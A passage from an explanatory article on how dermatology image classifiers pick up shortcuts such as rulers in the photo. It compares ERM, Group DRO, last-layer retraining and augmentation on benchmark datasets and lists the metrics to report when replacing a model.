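Here *d<sub>c</sub>* is the image's distance from the boundary between diagnoses, and *d<sub>g</sub>* is its distance from the target group. Images that are informative and resemble the group therefore count most. On ISIC 2019, the F1 score rose from 0.743 to 0.780 for younger patients and from 0.758 to 0.796 for older ones. Performance also improved for both skin-tone groups in a second dataset.

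The principle applies to artifacts better than the method does. A missed melanoma harms the patient whether or not the photo includes a ruler, so a team should try to reduce the large groups' loss in accuracy before accepting it. But unlike age and skin tone, which are traits of the patient and can bear on the diagnosis, a ruler's presence depends on how someone took the picture. Part of the large groups' accuracy came from the ruler, and the team can't preserve that part without leaving the shortcut in place.

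A program also can't send the old model only the images where the ruler shortcut gives the right answer, because identifying them requires the diagnosis. It could use one model for images with rulers and another for images without. In the ruler dataset, the model for images without rulers would train on 7,200 benign lesions and 200 malignant ones, and would learn to classify almost everything as benign. Unless the team also balanced the classes within each model's training data, choosing a model by whether a ruler is present would recreate the shortcut.

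Results on Waterbirds are consistent with this. When Tan and colleagues trained separate classifiers for land and water backgrounds, accuracy fell from 85.6% with ERM to 74.6%, and accuracy on the worse background fell from 84.2% to 64.5%.

### The benchmark case for keeping ERM

A third position is to keep ERM unless another method reliably beats it. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical datasets, and no method, including Group DRO, was significantly better than ERM in the worst group or overall. Choosing the ERM model by its worst-group performance significantly improved worst-group AUC without a significant loss in overall AUC.

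Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after thorough tuning on seven image datasets. Compared with ERM, Group DRO performed better for both groups on one dataset, better for only the weaker group on another, and worse for both on the other five. RandAugment, which applies random changes to the training images, matched or improved on ERM for both groups on all seven.

These benchmarks mostly concern age, sex, race and skin tone, which don't necessarily act as shortcuts. Yang and colleagues separated the types of problem and found consistent gains over ERM when the problem was misleading correlations or rare classes, but little or no gain when attributes were merely rare or absent from training. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds, but it lowered worst-group accuracy from 68.6% to 67.1% on MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection where the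 main problem was rare attributes.

Waterbirds was also the exception for Tan and colleagues, with no trade-off. Last-layer retraining raised average accuracy there from 85.6% to 89.8%, because about half the test images have a misleading background. That share is far above the break-even point in the ruler example.

Another score measured how similar each model's error rates were on the two backgrounds, for each kind of bird, with 100 meaning identical. ERM scored 67 and RandAugment 69, so augmentation evidently left most of the shortcut in place. Last-layer retraining scored 98. Group DRO scored only 67, far lower than expected from its results elsewhere.

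The benchmarks therefore only weakly support keeping a model that has been shown to respond to rulers. They more strongly support retuning ERM as a baseline and expecting little from retraining when the artifact barely predicts the class, as in the low-bias dermoscopy experiments, where Group DRO did worse than ERM.

### What to report when replacing the model

The people who will use the new model need enough information to repeat the comparison for their own clinic. The team should report the following for the old model, the new one and the retuned ERM baseline:

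- accuracy in all four groups, with the number of test images and a confidence interval for each
- average accuracy for the original mix of images and for the mix expected in use, together with the break-even share of conflicting cases
- sensitivity, specificity and precision at the operating threshold, and the assumed cost of a missed melanoma relative to a false alarm
- calibration error and AUC, separately for images with and without the artifact
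- the change in output when someone adds the artifact to the same lesions
- the number of lesions that only the old model classified correctly, and the number that only the new one did

The last item matters because a net loss of four points could mean that the new model misclassifies 4% of lesions that the old one got right, or that it misclassifies 10% and corrects another 6%. A dermatologist should review the newly missed melanomas. If many are of one kind, the team may be able to correct these errors by adding similar images to the training data.

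The report should also state how often rulers appear in the clinic's images. Staff can track this rate without waiting for diagnoses, and a marked change is a reason to repeat the break-even calculation.
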